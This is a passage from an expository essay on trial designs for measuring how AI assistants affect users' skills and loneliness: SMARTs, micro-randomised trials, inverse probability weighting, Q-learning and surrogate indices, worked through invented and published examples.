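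The Coronary Drug Project, a heart drug trial, provides a better test. Patients who took their placebo regularly survived longer than those who didn't, which the placebo itself presumably couldn't explain. Critics cited this as evidence that researchers can't generally adjust for whether people follow their treatment. In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2018) say that their earlier work had shown a valid adjustment was possible in this trial, and they reanalysed it using inverse probability weighting. However, chat logs contain much less information about a person's health than the records of a closely monitored drug trial.

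A flawed g-method can make a fragile result look rigorous. In the aspirin trial, Kim and colleagues used the g-formula to estimate what would have happened if no one had taken aspirin, and the result suggested that outcomes would have been worse than those observed. A doubly robust method found no significant difference. A researcher who used only the g-formula might have reported a benefit from aspirin.

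Some questions don't need g-methods. Keogh, Daniel and colleagues (2017) show in *Analysis of Longitudinal Studies With Repeated Outcome Measures* that standard regression can estimate some effects even when confounders change over time. The effect of Nora's use from July onwards is one of them.

For sustained use, g-methods are still the better choice, but how far to trust their results depends on the question and the data. An estimate of what a modest cut in use would do over three months, based on regular surveys and a large effective sample, could help researchers decide which trials to run. But an estimate of the effect of a year of daily use compared with none, based only on chat logs, would mostly reflect the models' assumptions.

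A deactivation experiment on AI assistants could show how far to trust g-methods here. If the experiment surveyed people and recorded their use for several months before the deactivation, researchers could compare estimates from g-methods with the experiment's randomised result, as the Facebook and Instagram researchers did with ordinary methods.

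## Trials that randomise the same people more than once

When people choose how much to use an assistant, researchers using inverse probability weighting must estimate how likely each person's choice was at every step. A researcher who randomises people again partway through a study sets these probabilities and so knows them. The usual design is the sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART), which Susan Murphy developed from earlier work by Lavori and Dawson, according to *Time-varying SMART design and data analysis methods for evaluating adaptive intervention effects*.

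### Direct answers or hints

In a hypothetical trial, 800 trainee programmers use an AI assistant at work for 24 weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, get an assistant that answers directly, and the other half get one that gives hints first. They all take a test of unaided performance, scored from 0 to 100, at the start, at week 8 and at week 24.

At week 8, trainees who score at least as high as they did at the start carry on as before. SMART researchers call them responders. The computer randomises the rest, the non-responders, to one of two additions: scheduled practice without the assistant, or a weekly cap on their use of it.

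The trial has four embedded regimes, meaning dynamic treatment regimes built into its design:

- Direct answers, adding unaided practice if the score falls.
- Direct answers, adding a weekly cap if the score falls.
- Hints first, adding unaided practice if the score falls.
- Hints first, adding a weekly cap if the score falls.

*A joint longitudinal-survival framework for dynamic treatment regimen evaluation* (Chen and Hartman, 2026) describes a cancer trial design with the same layout. It defines each regime by the initial treatment, what responders get next and what non-responders get next. Every regime covers both responders and non-responders, so a trainee who starts with hints and keeps up their score has followed both of the regimes that start with hints.

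| Assistant | Score at week 8 | From week 8 | People | Average score at week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Held | No change | 160 | 70 |
| Direct answers | Fell | Unaided practice | 120 | 64 |
| Direct answers | Fell | Weekly cap | 120 | 55 |
| Hints first | Held | No change | 200 | 70 |
| Hints first | Fell | Unaided practice | 100 | 60 |
| Hints first | Fell | Weekly cap | 100 | 58 |

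### The average score under one regime

Three hundred people followed the regime of hints first, with practice if the score fell. They were the 200 responders and the 100 non-responders who got practice. Their simple average, (200 × 70 + 100 × 60)/300 = 66.7, is too high because responders make up two-thirds of these 300 people but only half of the 400 who started with hints. The other 100 non-responders got the cap. If everyone had followed this regime, half would have averaged 70 and half 60, for an overall average of 65.

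Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer. A responder needed one coin toss to come out the right way, with a probability of 1/2, and so gets a weight of 2. A non-responder needed two, with a probability of 1/4, and gets a weight of 4. The weighted average is

(200 × 2 × 70 + 100 × 4 × 60) / (200 × 2 + 100 × 4) = 52,000/800 = 65

The weights add up to 800, so the 300 people stand in for everyone in the trial.

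*Bayesian integration G-formula for platform SMART designs allowing for adding new treatments* (Wang, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard error of such an average as √(Σw²(Y − μ)²)/n, where w is a person's weight, Y their score, μ the weighted average and n the number of people in the trial. If scores within each row of the table have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 0.68 and the 95% interval runs from 63.7 to 66.3.

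The effective sample size is 267, compared with 200 per regime if the researcher had randomised the 800 people once, among the four complete regimes. The SMART's is larger because its analysis uses the 200 responders for both hints regimes. This overlap also makes the estimates for those two regimes correlated, and any comparison between them has to allow for that.

### What the known probabilities secure

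At week 8, a trainee's chance of getting practice depends only on whether their score fell. A bereavement or a loss of motivation may have caused the fall, but among trainees whose scores fell, it does not affect who gets practice. Let A₁ be the assistant, R whether the score held, A₂ what happens from week 8 and Y the final score. Then Y(a₁, a₂) is independent of A₂ given A₁ and R. This condition, called exchangeability, holds by design, even if nobody recorded causes such as bereavement. *Effects Among the Affected* (Montoya, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument for SMARTs in general.

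Positivity also holds for the embedded regimes, since every non-responder had an even chance of practice or the cap, but it doesn't hold for every possible regime. Responders had no chance of getting practice, so the trial can't estimate what practice would do for them. It also can't evaluate a rule that adds practice only after a fall of five points or more, because that rule adds nothing after smaller falls, and in the trial everyone with a smaller fall got practice or the cap. It could evaluate a rule that gives practice after large falls and the cap after small ones.

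Consistency still requires "scheduled practice" to mean much the same thing for everyone.

Two ordinary trials, one comparing assistants and the other comparing practice against a cap, would not fully replace the SMART. The second would recruit people whose scores had fallen, whatever assistant they had been using. In the invented data, practice beats the cap by 9 points after direct answers but by only 2 after hints, perhaps because trainees who got direct answers had practised less and so had more to gain.

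### Finding the best regime by working backwards

Direct answers with practice has the highest average of the four regimes at 66.4, followed by hints with practice at 65.0, hints with a cap at 64.0 and direct answers with a cap at 61.0. But hints looked better at week 8, when 50% of the hints group had held their scores, compared with 40% of the direct-answers group. A researcher who chose hints at that point and then looked for the best addition would have ended up with hints with practice.

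Q-learning avoids this mistake by starting with the last decision. The researcher first fits a regression that predicts non-responders' final scores from their history and the option they received from week 8 onward. For someone who had direct answers, the predicted scores are 64 with practice and 55 with a cap. For someone who had hints, they are 60 with practice and 58 with a cap.

The researcher then gives every non-responder the higher of their two predictions, as if everyone would make the best choice at week 8. Responders keep their actual scores. The average score is then 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 64 = 66.4 for direct answers and 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 65 for hints.

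In symbols, with H₁ and H₂ for what is on record before each decision, the two steps are

Q₂(h₂, a₂) = E[Y | H₂ = h₂, A₂ = a₂]

Q₁(h₁, a₁) = E[max Q₂(H₂, a₂) | H₁ = h₁, A₁ = a₁]

where the maximum is over the options open to that person at week 8. The best rule picks the option with the larger Q at each decision.

With four regimes, a researcher could compare the averages. Q-learning becomes useful when the rule can also depend on things such as a trainee's starting score or how many hours a day they use the assistant. The regressions must then model how the effects vary with these characteristics, and a badly specified regression can lead to the wrong rule even though the trial was randomised.

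Taking the maximum makes it hard to calculate confidence intervals. Suppose that practice and the cap work equally well after hints. One will still look better by chance, and Q-learning will pick it. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 10, the higher of the two averages will overestimate the true value by 0.56 points on average. Half of the hints group are non-responders, so the estimate for starting with hints is about 0.28 points too high. In the direct-answers group, practice is so far ahead that picking the higher average adds almost no bias. The comparison between the two assistants therefore slightly favours hints.

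The researcher can't subtract this bias, because its size depends on the true difference between practice and the cap. In the hints group the estimated difference is 2 points with a standard error of 1.4, which is compatible with no difference. When the two options are nearly tied, the usual formulas and the standard bootstrap (which re-estimates the result on resampled data) can produce confidence intervals that miss the true value too often. Statisticians have developed intervals that become wider when a tie is plausible. A simpler remedy is to choose the rule with one part of the data and evaluate it with the rest, but this makes the estimate less precise. Comparing regimes named before the trial avoids the problem, though the researcher still has to correct for making several comparisons.

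### How many people a SMART needs

Eight hundred people aren't enough to show which of the two best regimes is better. They differ by 1.4 points with a standard error of 0.95, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 3.3.

The sample needed depends mainly on the size of the difference, the share of responders and which comparison matters. For two regimes that start with different assistants, a common approximation for the total number of people is

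n = (31.4/d²) × (2 − r)

where d is the difference in standard deviations and r is the share of responders. The first factor is what an ordinary two-group trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The second is there because only half of the non-responders follow any one regime. With half the people responding, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 520 people. A difference of 0.1, the size of the drop in loneliness after two weeks without AI assistants, requires about 4,700.

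Comparing practice with the cap uses only the non-responders. To detect a difference of 0.3 between practice and the cap, the trial has to start with about 700 people, or 1,400 to detect it separately for each assistant.

Petrakos, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Power Analysis for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials*, criticise such formulas for assuming, among other things, that groups are equal in size and that every initial treatment has the same response rate. The formulas also ignore drop-out, so researchers usually guess a drop-out rate and recruit extra people. Petrakos and colleagues instead simulate the full trial using models fitted to data from a pilot trial. Their results were similar to a standard calculator's for large differences but not for small ones.

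They also cite a review which found that 96% of published SMART protocols had enough people only for comparisons within a single stage. About a fifth of the protocols nevertheless aimed to compare whole regimes. This comparison is the purpose of the design, and a SMART can be too small to make it.

Geng, Odeny and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Strategies for Retention in Care among Persons Living with HIV*, aimed for precise estimates for the 15 whole regimes embedded in their Kenyan trial, rather than planning for a particular hypothesis test. They ran simulations based on local medical records, assuming that average outcomes under the regimes would lie between 75% and 90%. With 1,900 people, they expected the 95% intervals to average 3.6 to 4.9 percentage points wide.

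### Paying people to come to the clinic, and then stopping

The Kenyan trial tested ways to keep 1,809 adults who had recently started HIV treatment coming to the clinic. The researchers randomly assigned them to standard care, weekly text messages, or a payment of about $3 for each visit made on time. If someone was 14 days late for an appointment during the first year, the researchers randomised them again, to standard outreach, text messages plus payments, or a peer navigator (a lay health worker who helped with whatever was keeping them away). They also randomised people who had been assigned messages or payments and had no such lapse in the first year, either to continue with them or to stop.

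| Randomised comparison | Option | Outcome within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at the start | Standard care | 70.7% had no lapse |
| | Text messages | 71.7% had no lapse |
| | Payments | 79.7% had no lapse |
| After a lapse | Standard outreach | 55.7% returned |
| | Messages and payments | 69.5% returned |
| | Peer navigator | 69.1% returned |
| No lapse in a year of payments | Stop | 60.3% had no lapse |
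| | Continue | 83.5% had no lapse |
| No lapse in a year of messages | Stop | 72.2% had no lapse |
| | Continue | 67.8% had no lapse |

A trial that randomised people only once would have ended after a year, when payments had the better results. It would not have measured the effect of stopping them. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, continuing the payments raised the share of people without a lapse by 28.6 percentage points compared with stopping them (95% interval 19.9 to 37.3). Stopping the text messages made no clear difference.

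Paying people for one year and then stopping, with standard outreach for anyone who lapsed, increased time in care over the full two years by 2.2 percentage points compared with standard care (−1.4 to 5.9), so it was not clearly better. The most successful regime continued the payments and gave a navigator to anyone who lapsed. People in this regime were in care for 90.4% of the time, 7.2 points more than with standard care throughout (3.7 to 10.7).

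The estimates for people randomised again after a lapse are less precise, because only 312 people reached that stage, fewer than the researchers had expected. The interval for the benefit of a navigator over standard outreach runs from 0.6 to 27.6 percentage points.

Stopping the payments may have harmed people they had never helped. Out of every 100 people, the payments prevented about 10 lapses in the first year. Among the 80 or so who did not lapse that year, about 18 more later lapsed if the payments stopped than if they continued. Geng and colleagues point out that this is more people than the payments had helped.

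Montoya and colleagues used the same trial to examine who was harmed by stopping the payments. Nobody can observe how much a particular person gained from the payments, so they predicted it from characteristics recorded at the start, such as age, income and distance to the clinic. Stopping appeared to do more harm to people with larger predicted gains, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.067), even with about 1,800 people.

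### Randomising use and then withdrawal

The same design could separate the effects of starting to use an AI assistant from the effects of stopping. Suppose a researcher recruits 900 people who seldom use AI and gives an assistant to 600 of them, chosen at random. After eleven months, the researcher takes it away from 300 of the 600, again chosen at random. Everyone answers a loneliness survey at the end of the year.

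In the earlier invented example, loneliness averaged 40 without the chatbot, 46 after a full year of use and 50 after withdrawal at eleven months. If everyone kept to their assigned condition, the trial would estimate three effects:

| Comparison | Effect | Difference in loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Full year of use against none | Sustained use | 6 |
| Use then withdrawal against a full year of use | Stopping | 4 |
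| Use then withdrawal against none | Carryover | 10 |

A deactivation experiment on existing users estimates only the effect of stopping. Liu and colleagues randomised access to an assistant in their fraction experiments, but then took it away from everyone who had it. They could therefore compare people who lost the assistant with people who never had it, but not with people who kept it.

To measure skills, everyone would take the final test unaided, including those who still had the assistant. If the people who had spent a month without it did better than those who had kept it, a month of ordinary work had restored some of their skill. If they still did worse than the people who never had it, the loss had lasted more than a month.

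The computer should randomise all 600 people at eleven months, including those who have lost interest in the assistant. *Experimental Manipulations to Test Theory-Driven Mechanisms of Cognitive Behavior Therapy* distinguishes this kind of SMART, which randomises everyone again at a fixed time, from one in which the second randomisation depends on how people respond. If the researcher randomised only those still using the assistant, the comparison between stopping and continuing would be fair for them. But the group that never had an assistant includes people who would have lost interest if they had been given one, so comparing it with either the stopping or the continuing group would not be fair.

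### SMARTs involving chatbots

As of December 2026, no sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART) of a general-purpose AI assistant appears to have been published. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), which reviews trials of people who use an algorithm repeatedly, does not list SMARTs as a separate design. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* randomised doctors at three points, but they answered questions about imaginary cases rather than using an AI system.

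The closest trial is a pilot of a health-coaching app in Singapore. *Feasibility of the “LvL UP” trial* (Zheng, Castro and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 82 people to the app and 41 to a control app for eight weeks. A rule-based chatbot did the coaching, following a script, and was much more limited than ChatGPT. Participants also nominated a friend to support them. After four weeks, the researchers randomised the 38 non-responders again, to continue as before or have three additional sessions with a human coach.

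This trial randomised people with unequal probabilities, so its weights differ from those in the invented example. A responder had a 2/3 chance of getting the coaching app, so their weight was 1.5. A non-responder had a 2/3 chance of getting the app and then a 1/2 chance of each option, so their weight was 3.

Mental wellbeing, scored from 14 to 70, rose by 2.1 points more in the app group than in the control group, but the interval included zero (−0.6 to 4.8). The pilot tested whether such a trial is practical, and it mostly was. More than 90% of participants stayed to the end, but only 39.5% of those with the coaching app completed the planned number of chatbot sessions, against a target of 70%.

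### Deciding who has responded

The pilot counted people as non-responders if they completed fewer than six chatbot sessions or rated the sessions below four out of five. This definition measures engagement, so someone who felt much better after three sessions and stopped would count as a non-responder.

A small change in a definition can also move people from one group to the other. In the cancer pilot that Petrakos and colleagues used for their simulations, a patient whose distress rose from 4 to 5 out of 10 still counted as a responder, while a patient who started at 5 had to improve to count as one.

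Measurement error adds to the problem. In the invented trial, about half of the trainees whose skill had not changed would score lower at week 8 by chance. If the difference between two scores from an unchanged trainee has a standard deviation of 5 points, counting only falls of more than 5 points would reduce these false alarms to 16% of unchanged trainees. It would also miss half of the trainees whose skill had truly fallen by 5 points. The trial fairly tests whichever rule it uses, but it can't show that a different cut-off would have been worse.

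### People who leave or don't comply

People who drop out before week 8 never reach the second randomisation. Suppose 40 trainees who would have been non-responders leave the hints group early. Of the 160 non-responders who remain, 80 get practice, and the weighted average for hints with practice becomes 65.6 instead of 65. The error would be larger if those who left were doing worse than other non-responders.

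Geng and colleagues reduced this problem by treating a missed appointment as a reason to randomise someone again. They tried to contact anyone who missed one, and after 28 days they randomised even those they couldn't reach. As a result, 96% of the people who lapsed entered the second randomisation. A trial of assistants could likewise count a missed week-8 test as non-response, but the researcher would still need a final score from each person.

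Others stay but don't follow the regime they were assigned. In the Singapore pilot, only 10 of the 19 people offered human coaching attended all three sessions. A trainee who reaches the weekly cap can open another company's chatbot. The weighted average then reflects the result of assigning the regime, whether or not people followed it, as an intention-to-treat effect does. Estimating what would happen if everyone followed the regime again requires g-methods, and a record of why some people didn't.

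### Few decisions over a long time

Most SMARTs have only two stages, because the groups shrink quickly. If half of the 100 trainees with hints and practice had another fall at week 16, and the computer divided them between two further options, each option would have 25 people. An assistant can change its behaviour far more often than a SMART randomises people. Fresh and Shin suggest randomising messages within a conversation, which extends the same idea. The probabilities can depend on what has been said so far.

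SMARTs also tend to take longer than trials that randomise people once, as Wang, Cheng and Wahed (2025) point out in *Interim Analysis in Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials for Survival Outcomes*. *Interventions for methamphetamine use among people on methadone maintenance treatment in Vietnam* describes a two-stage trial that began enrolling people in June 2021 and finished collecting data in May 2024. The Kenyan trial took more than four and a half years from the first enrolment to the last follow-up. Wang, Cheng and Wahed propose planned checks of the results during a SMART, so that researchers can stop early if one regime is clearly better.

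Conditions can change a lot during such a trial. Geng and colleagues replaced their main outcome midway because clinics had begun to monitor the virus more consistently and switch patients' drugs sooner. The pandemic closed a university to in-person activities during the SMART of an exercise app described in *Effects of Using a Smartphone App Combined With Behavior Change Techniques*, so the researchers had to text participants their new assignments.

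An AI assistant would probably go through several versions during a trial of this length. Suppose hints with practice averages 65 points among 500 trainees who enrol before an update and 69 among 300 who enrol after it. Pooling the two groups gives an average of 66.5, which is not accurate for either version. Using only the later trainees avoids this problem but discards most of the data. The method by Wang, Bose and colleagues, designed for trials that add a treatment partway through, is a compromise that uses results from earlier participants to inform the estimates for later ones.

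If every group gets the update on the same day, comparisons among people who enrolled at the same time remain fair. But some trainees will have used the old version before week 8 and the new one afterwards, a sequence that no future user will experience. If the provider kept the old version running until the trial ended, the regimes would stay well defined, but by then few people outside the trial might still be using that version.

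## Randomising an assistant's behaviour session by session

In the invented trial of trainee programmers, each person kept the same kind of assistant for all 24 weeks. The assistant could instead give either a hint or the full answer, chosen at random for each request. This would be a micro-randomised trial, a design researchers have mostly used to test phone messages that encourage healthy behaviour.

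### Five decisions a day

HeartSteps is an app that encourages inactive adults to walk more. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, explain how the app's six-week trial worked and analyse data from 37 participants.

Decision points are the moments when the app might act. HeartSteps had five a day, or 210 over the trial, at times each participant chose, such as lunch or the evening commute. At each one, the app checked whether the person was available. It sent nothing if they seemed to be driving, were already walking, or had switched suggestions off, which they could do for up to eight hours. The trial therefore provides no evidence about suggestions sent when people were unavailable.

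If the person was available, the app had a 0.6 probability of sending a suggestion to move. The researchers had aimed for two suggestions a day, to avoid annoying people. In a pilot, about one a day went unseen in a bag or coat pocket, so they raised the probability to compensate.

The proximal outcome, the one measured soon after each randomisation, was the number of steps a person took in the next 30 minutes. Five minutes would have given people too little time to act, and an hour would have included too much unrelated walking.

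On average, a suggestion increased steps by about 14% (95% interval −1% to 31%). The effect was about 66% on the first day but only 16% midway through the trial, perhaps because people got used to the suggestions or tired of them. The 66% and 16% figures come from a model that assumes the effect changes steadily from day to day. Under that model, suggestions would have reduced walking by a fifth by the last day, so it probably exaggerates the decline in the final weeks.

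### Departing once from the usual pattern

The 14% is an average causal excursion effect, the effect of departing once from the usual pattern, averaged over the histories people had. At decision point t it is

βₜ = E[Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1]

where Āₜ₋₁ is the sequence of suggestions and non-suggestions the person had already been assigned, Yₜ₊₁ is the proximal outcome, and Iₜ = 1 means that the person is available. In words, people follow the trial's random schedule up to t, and the researcher then compares sending a suggestion with not sending one.

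If the probability of a suggestion never changes, researchers can estimate a suggestion's effect by taking the decision points when people were available and comparing average outcomes after those with and without a suggestion. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, developed a more general method, weighted and centred least squares. It uses people's histories, such as their steps in the previous half hour, to reduce noise. A poor model of how history affects walking doesn't bias the estimate, because the researcher knows the probability of a suggestion at each decision point.

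Boruvka and colleagues advise researchers always to report how often people received the treatment, because the effect depends on it. Guo, Richardson and Robins (2021), in *Discussion of 'Estimating time-varying causal excursion effect in mobile health with binary outcomes'*, show how much this can matter, using an example with two decision points and a treatment meant to prevent a bad outcome. People who get no treatment at the second point have a 25% chance of the bad outcome. Treatment at that point lowers the chance to 9% for people who were not treated at the first point, but raises it to 68% for people who were.

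Treatment at the second point lowers the average chance of a bad outcome from 25% to 15% if 10% of people were treated at the first point, but raises it to 39% if half were. Researchers who tried the treatment sparingly in a pilot, liked the result and then used it more often would find that it now did harm.

### Why the effects don't add up

The same dependence on history means that the effect of a sustained change isn't generally the sum of single effects. Suppose trainees make 20 requests a month, and each hint adds 0.2 points to their score on a monthly unaided test. Suppose also that anyone who gets more than 15 hints in a month loses patience, switches to a rival assistant that gives answers, and gains nothing. If the assistant tosses a fair coin at each request to decide whether to give a hint, fewer than 1% of trainees get more than 15. The average effect of one hint is then about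 0.18 points, and 20 of these add up to 3.5 points. But giving a hint at every request would have no effect on scores, because every trainee would switch.

The error could also go the other way, if people only start to think for themselves once they can count on getting hints.

Another problem with proximal effects is that people may compensate later. Someone who takes a walk after a suggestion at lunch might skip their evening walk, and an outcome measured over 30 minutes would miss this.

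### Linking one step to the final outcome

Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, defines a similar effect on a distal outcome, one measured at the end of the study. Let D be the trial's random schedule and Y the final outcome. The effect is

τₜ = E[Y(D, but with Aₜ = 1) − Y(D, but with Aₜ = 0)]

where people follow the trial's schedule both before and after t. Anyone unavailable at t gets no treatment in either case.

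This definition includes the step's later consequences. For example, suppose each hint adds 0.5 points to a final score, but a hint at the first of two requests makes 20% of people skip the second, where they would have had a 50% chance of getting a hint. Those skipped requests reduce the average score by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 points, so the first hint's distal effect is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 points.

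The estimator has two stages. Researchers first fit a model that predicts the final outcome from a person's history and current treatment. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be its predictions with and without treatment at t, p the probability of treatment, and m = (1 − p)μ₁ + pμ₀. For each available decision point, they then calculate

(Y − m)/p if the person got the treatment, and −(Y − m)/(1 − p) if not

and count unavailable points as zero. The average over people and decision points is the estimated effect. A bad prediction model makes it less precise but doesn't bias it. The coin tosses secure exchangeability and positivity, but the method still assumes consistency and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome.

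Qian applied this to HeartSteps, with average daily steps in the sixth week as the distal outcome. A suggestion during the first five weeks raised it by an estimated 69 steps a day (95% interval −107 to 245). For the first suggestion, the estimate was 344 steps (−74 to 761), and it fell by 3.4 steps with each later decision point (−7.5 to 0.7). Qian concludes that early suggestions may matter more for forming a habit, but all three intervals include zero, so this is better treated as a hypothesis. The app also kept sending suggestions during the sixth week, and the earlier ones might have had different effects if it had stopped.

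These figures also show that adding up the effects would reveal little. The first five weeks had 175 decision points, and 175 effects of 69 steps add up to about 12,000 extra steps a day, which is not believable. The interval for the sum would run from 19,000 fewer steps to 43,000 more.

### Combining slow and fast changes

Some features of an assistant change every few months and others with every reply. *Evaluating Time-Varying Treatment Effects in Hybrid SMART-MRT Designs* (Li, Nahum-Shani and Dempsey, 2026) analyses trials that randomise both kinds of feature by combining a SMART with a micro-randomised trial. The table applies the paper's four questions to trainees whom a SMART assigns to regimes with unaided practice or a weekly cap.

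| Question | What the analysis does with the other component |
|---|---|
| Is practice or a cap better when the current reply is a hint? | Fixes the current reply |
| Is a hint or an answer better for people following the practice regime? | Fixes the regime |
| Is practice or a cap better overall? | Averages over hints and answers |
| Is a hint or an answer better overall? | Averages over the regimes |

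The analysis fixes only the current reply and leaves all the earlier ones random. It can therefore show whether practice makes a single hint more useful, but not the effect of practice combined with months of constant hints.

One example is M-Bridge, a trial to reduce heavy drinking among first-year college students. It randomised students to an early or late online programme, and then randomised heavy drinkers to an email about sources of help or an invitation to talk to an online coach. Every two weeks, it also randomised whether a reminder to record their drinking stressed benefits to themselves or to others. The results suggested that starting early worked better with reminders that stressed benefits to others, at least at first.

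Among students who started late, the estimated average for the most drinks in a day was 4.5 with the coach (95% interval 3.3 to 5.8) and 3.4 with the email (2.3 to 4.6). Only heavy drinkers got the coach or the email, and they made up about 27% of the full trial. If their share was similar in the 428 students analysed, heavy drinkers given the coach would have to average about four more drinks than those given the email to produce this gap, so chance probably explains much of it. Li, Nahum-Shani and Dempsey leave distal outcomes, such as a final test of skill, to future work.

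### Hints or answers at every request

Suppose 800 trainees each make 40 requests a month. The assistant excludes urgent faults, then randomly gives either a hint or an answer, with equal probability. The proximal outcome is whether the next code the trainee writes alone passes its tests, and the distal outcome is the monthly unaided test.

The trial would measure the immediate effect of a hint precisely. With 32,000 coin tosses in a month and a success rate of about half, the 95% interval would extend about one percentage point either side of the estimate. Researchers could also see whether hints help more after a failed attempt and whether they help less as the months go by.

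The micro-randomised trial would be much worse at estimating the effect of a month of hints, because tossing a coin every session gives everyone nearly the same total. Almost three-quarters of the trainees would get between 17 and 23 hints. Suppose that test scores have a standard deviation of 6 after adjusting for earlier scores. Even if the effects of hints added up, the estimated difference between 40 hints and none would have a standard error of 2.7 points. Randomising the same 800 people once, to all hints or all answers, would give a standard error of 0.42. The micro-randomised trial would need 40 times as many people to be as precise.

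A better design would randomise both trainees and requests. The computer would first randomly assign each trainee either a 20% or an 80% chance of getting a hint, then apply that chance separately to each request. Comparing the two groups' test scores would show the effect of 24 more hints a month, without having to add up the effects of single hints. Comparing the effect of a single hint between the groups would show whether it depends on how many hints trainees usually get.

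*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that 25 psychotherapy students used over five weeks to practise with simulated patients whenever they chose. After each session, the tool randomly picked one of four review activities. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, students rated one activity, comparing their own replies with the AI's suggestions, 1.29 points higher than a general reflection without AI feedback (95% interval 0.29 to 2.29). But in the session after this activity, they made less use of strong questions, one of the four skills measured. The researchers made 12 such comparisons, so this result could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, the students' ratings were a poor guide to what they learned.

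The ratings also have gaps. Students gave them after only 91 of 171 sessions, and a software fault sometimes hid the general reflection. Louie and colleagues treated the affected sessions as unavailable in their main analysis. Availability should depend only on what happens before randomisation, because removing sessions from only some conditions can bias the comparison.

### Carryover and users who notice

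The effect of one session often carries over to the next. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a trainee gets a hint or an answer in each session. Trainees who got an answer last time have a 50% chance of solving the next problem after another answer and a 60% chance after a hint. Those who got a hint last time have learned the method and have a 60% chance either way. The hint then raises the success rate by 10 points half the time and by nothing the other half, so its average effect is 5 points. This is correct for an assistant that mixes hints and answers, but it is half the benefit of a first hint. Researchers can check for carryover by estimating the effect separately for people who got a hint last time and people who got an answer.

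People other than the user can also carry effects from one session to another. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, an online maths platform, reports a trial that randomly assigned 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 to written hints or live tutoring. The platform then randomised each tutoring session between a human tutor and an AI model whose messages a human tutor checked. Pupils solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time after AI sessions and 60.7% after human ones, a difference of 5.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 12.4). But some tutors said they had picked up new ways of teaching from the AI's drafts. If they used these in their own sessions, the trial would have underestimated the difference.

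Users of a general-purpose assistant would soon notice that it sometimes withholds the answer. Someone who gets a hint might ask again, and if each request gets a new coin toss, they would have a 75% chance of getting the answer within two tries. Keeping the same decision for the whole problem prevents this, but users could still ask another chatbot or a colleague who got the answer.

Some trainees might also start trying harder before they ask, in case they only get a hint. They would do this before the coin toss, so it would improve their results in both conditions and wouldn't show up in the comparison. Randomising by the week would give people time to get used to each version, but there would be far fewer coin tosses.

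### Consent to continuous randomisation

Participants can consent once, at the start, to having the assistant's behaviour randomised each session. Asking them before every session would reveal each assignment and quickly become tiresome. They need to know what the assistant might do, how often it will vary, what the researchers will record, and that some versions may help them less. Researchers can explain this without disclosing individual assignments or which version they expect to work better. Terms of service accepted at sign-up would be a weak basis for an experiment on people's skills or loneliness.

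Pupils and tutors in the maths trial gave informed consent. The protocol for HeartSteps II, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, describes a year of continuous randomisation, with consent procedures that an ethics board approved before anyone enrolled. Over a year, people may forget that they are in a trial, and they may start confiding in a chatbot they first used for work. Researchers should therefore remind participants that they are in a trial and ask for consent again if their use changes.

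Participants also need to be able to opt out at particular moments, as HeartSteps users could. A trainee could press a button to get a full answer. If they press it before randomisation, the researcher should count them as unavailable. If they press it after getting a hint, the researcher should keep them in the hint group, because wanting to escape the hint is part of its effect.

An assistant's responses to some requests, such as those from a person in crisis, should never be randomised. A trial that varied how readily a companion app agrees with its users would have to exclude anyone who seemed delusional, so its results wouldn't apply to them.

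## Estimating effects over years from studies of weeks

Because the chatbot trials lasted only weeks, any estimate of what a year of use does depends on assumptions about how effects accumulate afterwards. The sum for repeated persuasive conversations also works for weeks of use. In an invented example, each week adds 0.05 standard deviations to a person's loneliness and a share r of the accumulated effect carries over to the next week, so the total after n weeks is

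0.05 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

| Share carried over each week | Effect after 4 weeks | Effect after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

A trial with 500 people in each group that measures loneliness only at the end has a standard error of about 0.06, so its 95% interval extends 0.12 either side of the estimate. That is barely precise enough to distinguish an effect of 0.09 after four weeks from one of 0.19, although the first has almost stopped growing and the second will grow fivefold. Adjusting for starting loneliness could cut the standard error to about 0.04, but the trial still couldn't distinguish an r of 0.8 from an r of 0.95, which produce effects that differ almost fourfold after a year.

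Surveying people again after they stop would reveal more about carryover. Four weeks after the trial, an effect with r = 0.5 would have nearly vanished, while one with r = 0.95 would still be 0.15. But this only works if stopping has no effect of its own, and the experiments that take assistants away give reason to doubt that.

The model also assumes that every week adds the same amount, which may be wrong. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, the engagement advantage of warm models shrank within a month.

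### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

Economists have the same problem with school reforms and job training, which can take years to affect people's earnings. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines a short trial with a second dataset that follows other people for longer. It uses surrogates, short-term outcomes that stand in for a long-term one.

For chatbots, the trial might last four weeks and measure loneliness and time spent with friends at the end. The second dataset could be a panel that measured both after a month, and loneliness again after a year. Let S be the outcomes at four weeks, X what researchers knew about people beforehand, Y loneliness after a year and Z the trial group. Researchers first use the panel to predict Y:

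h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This prediction is the surrogate index. They then calculate it for everyone in the trial and compare the averages of the two randomised groups:

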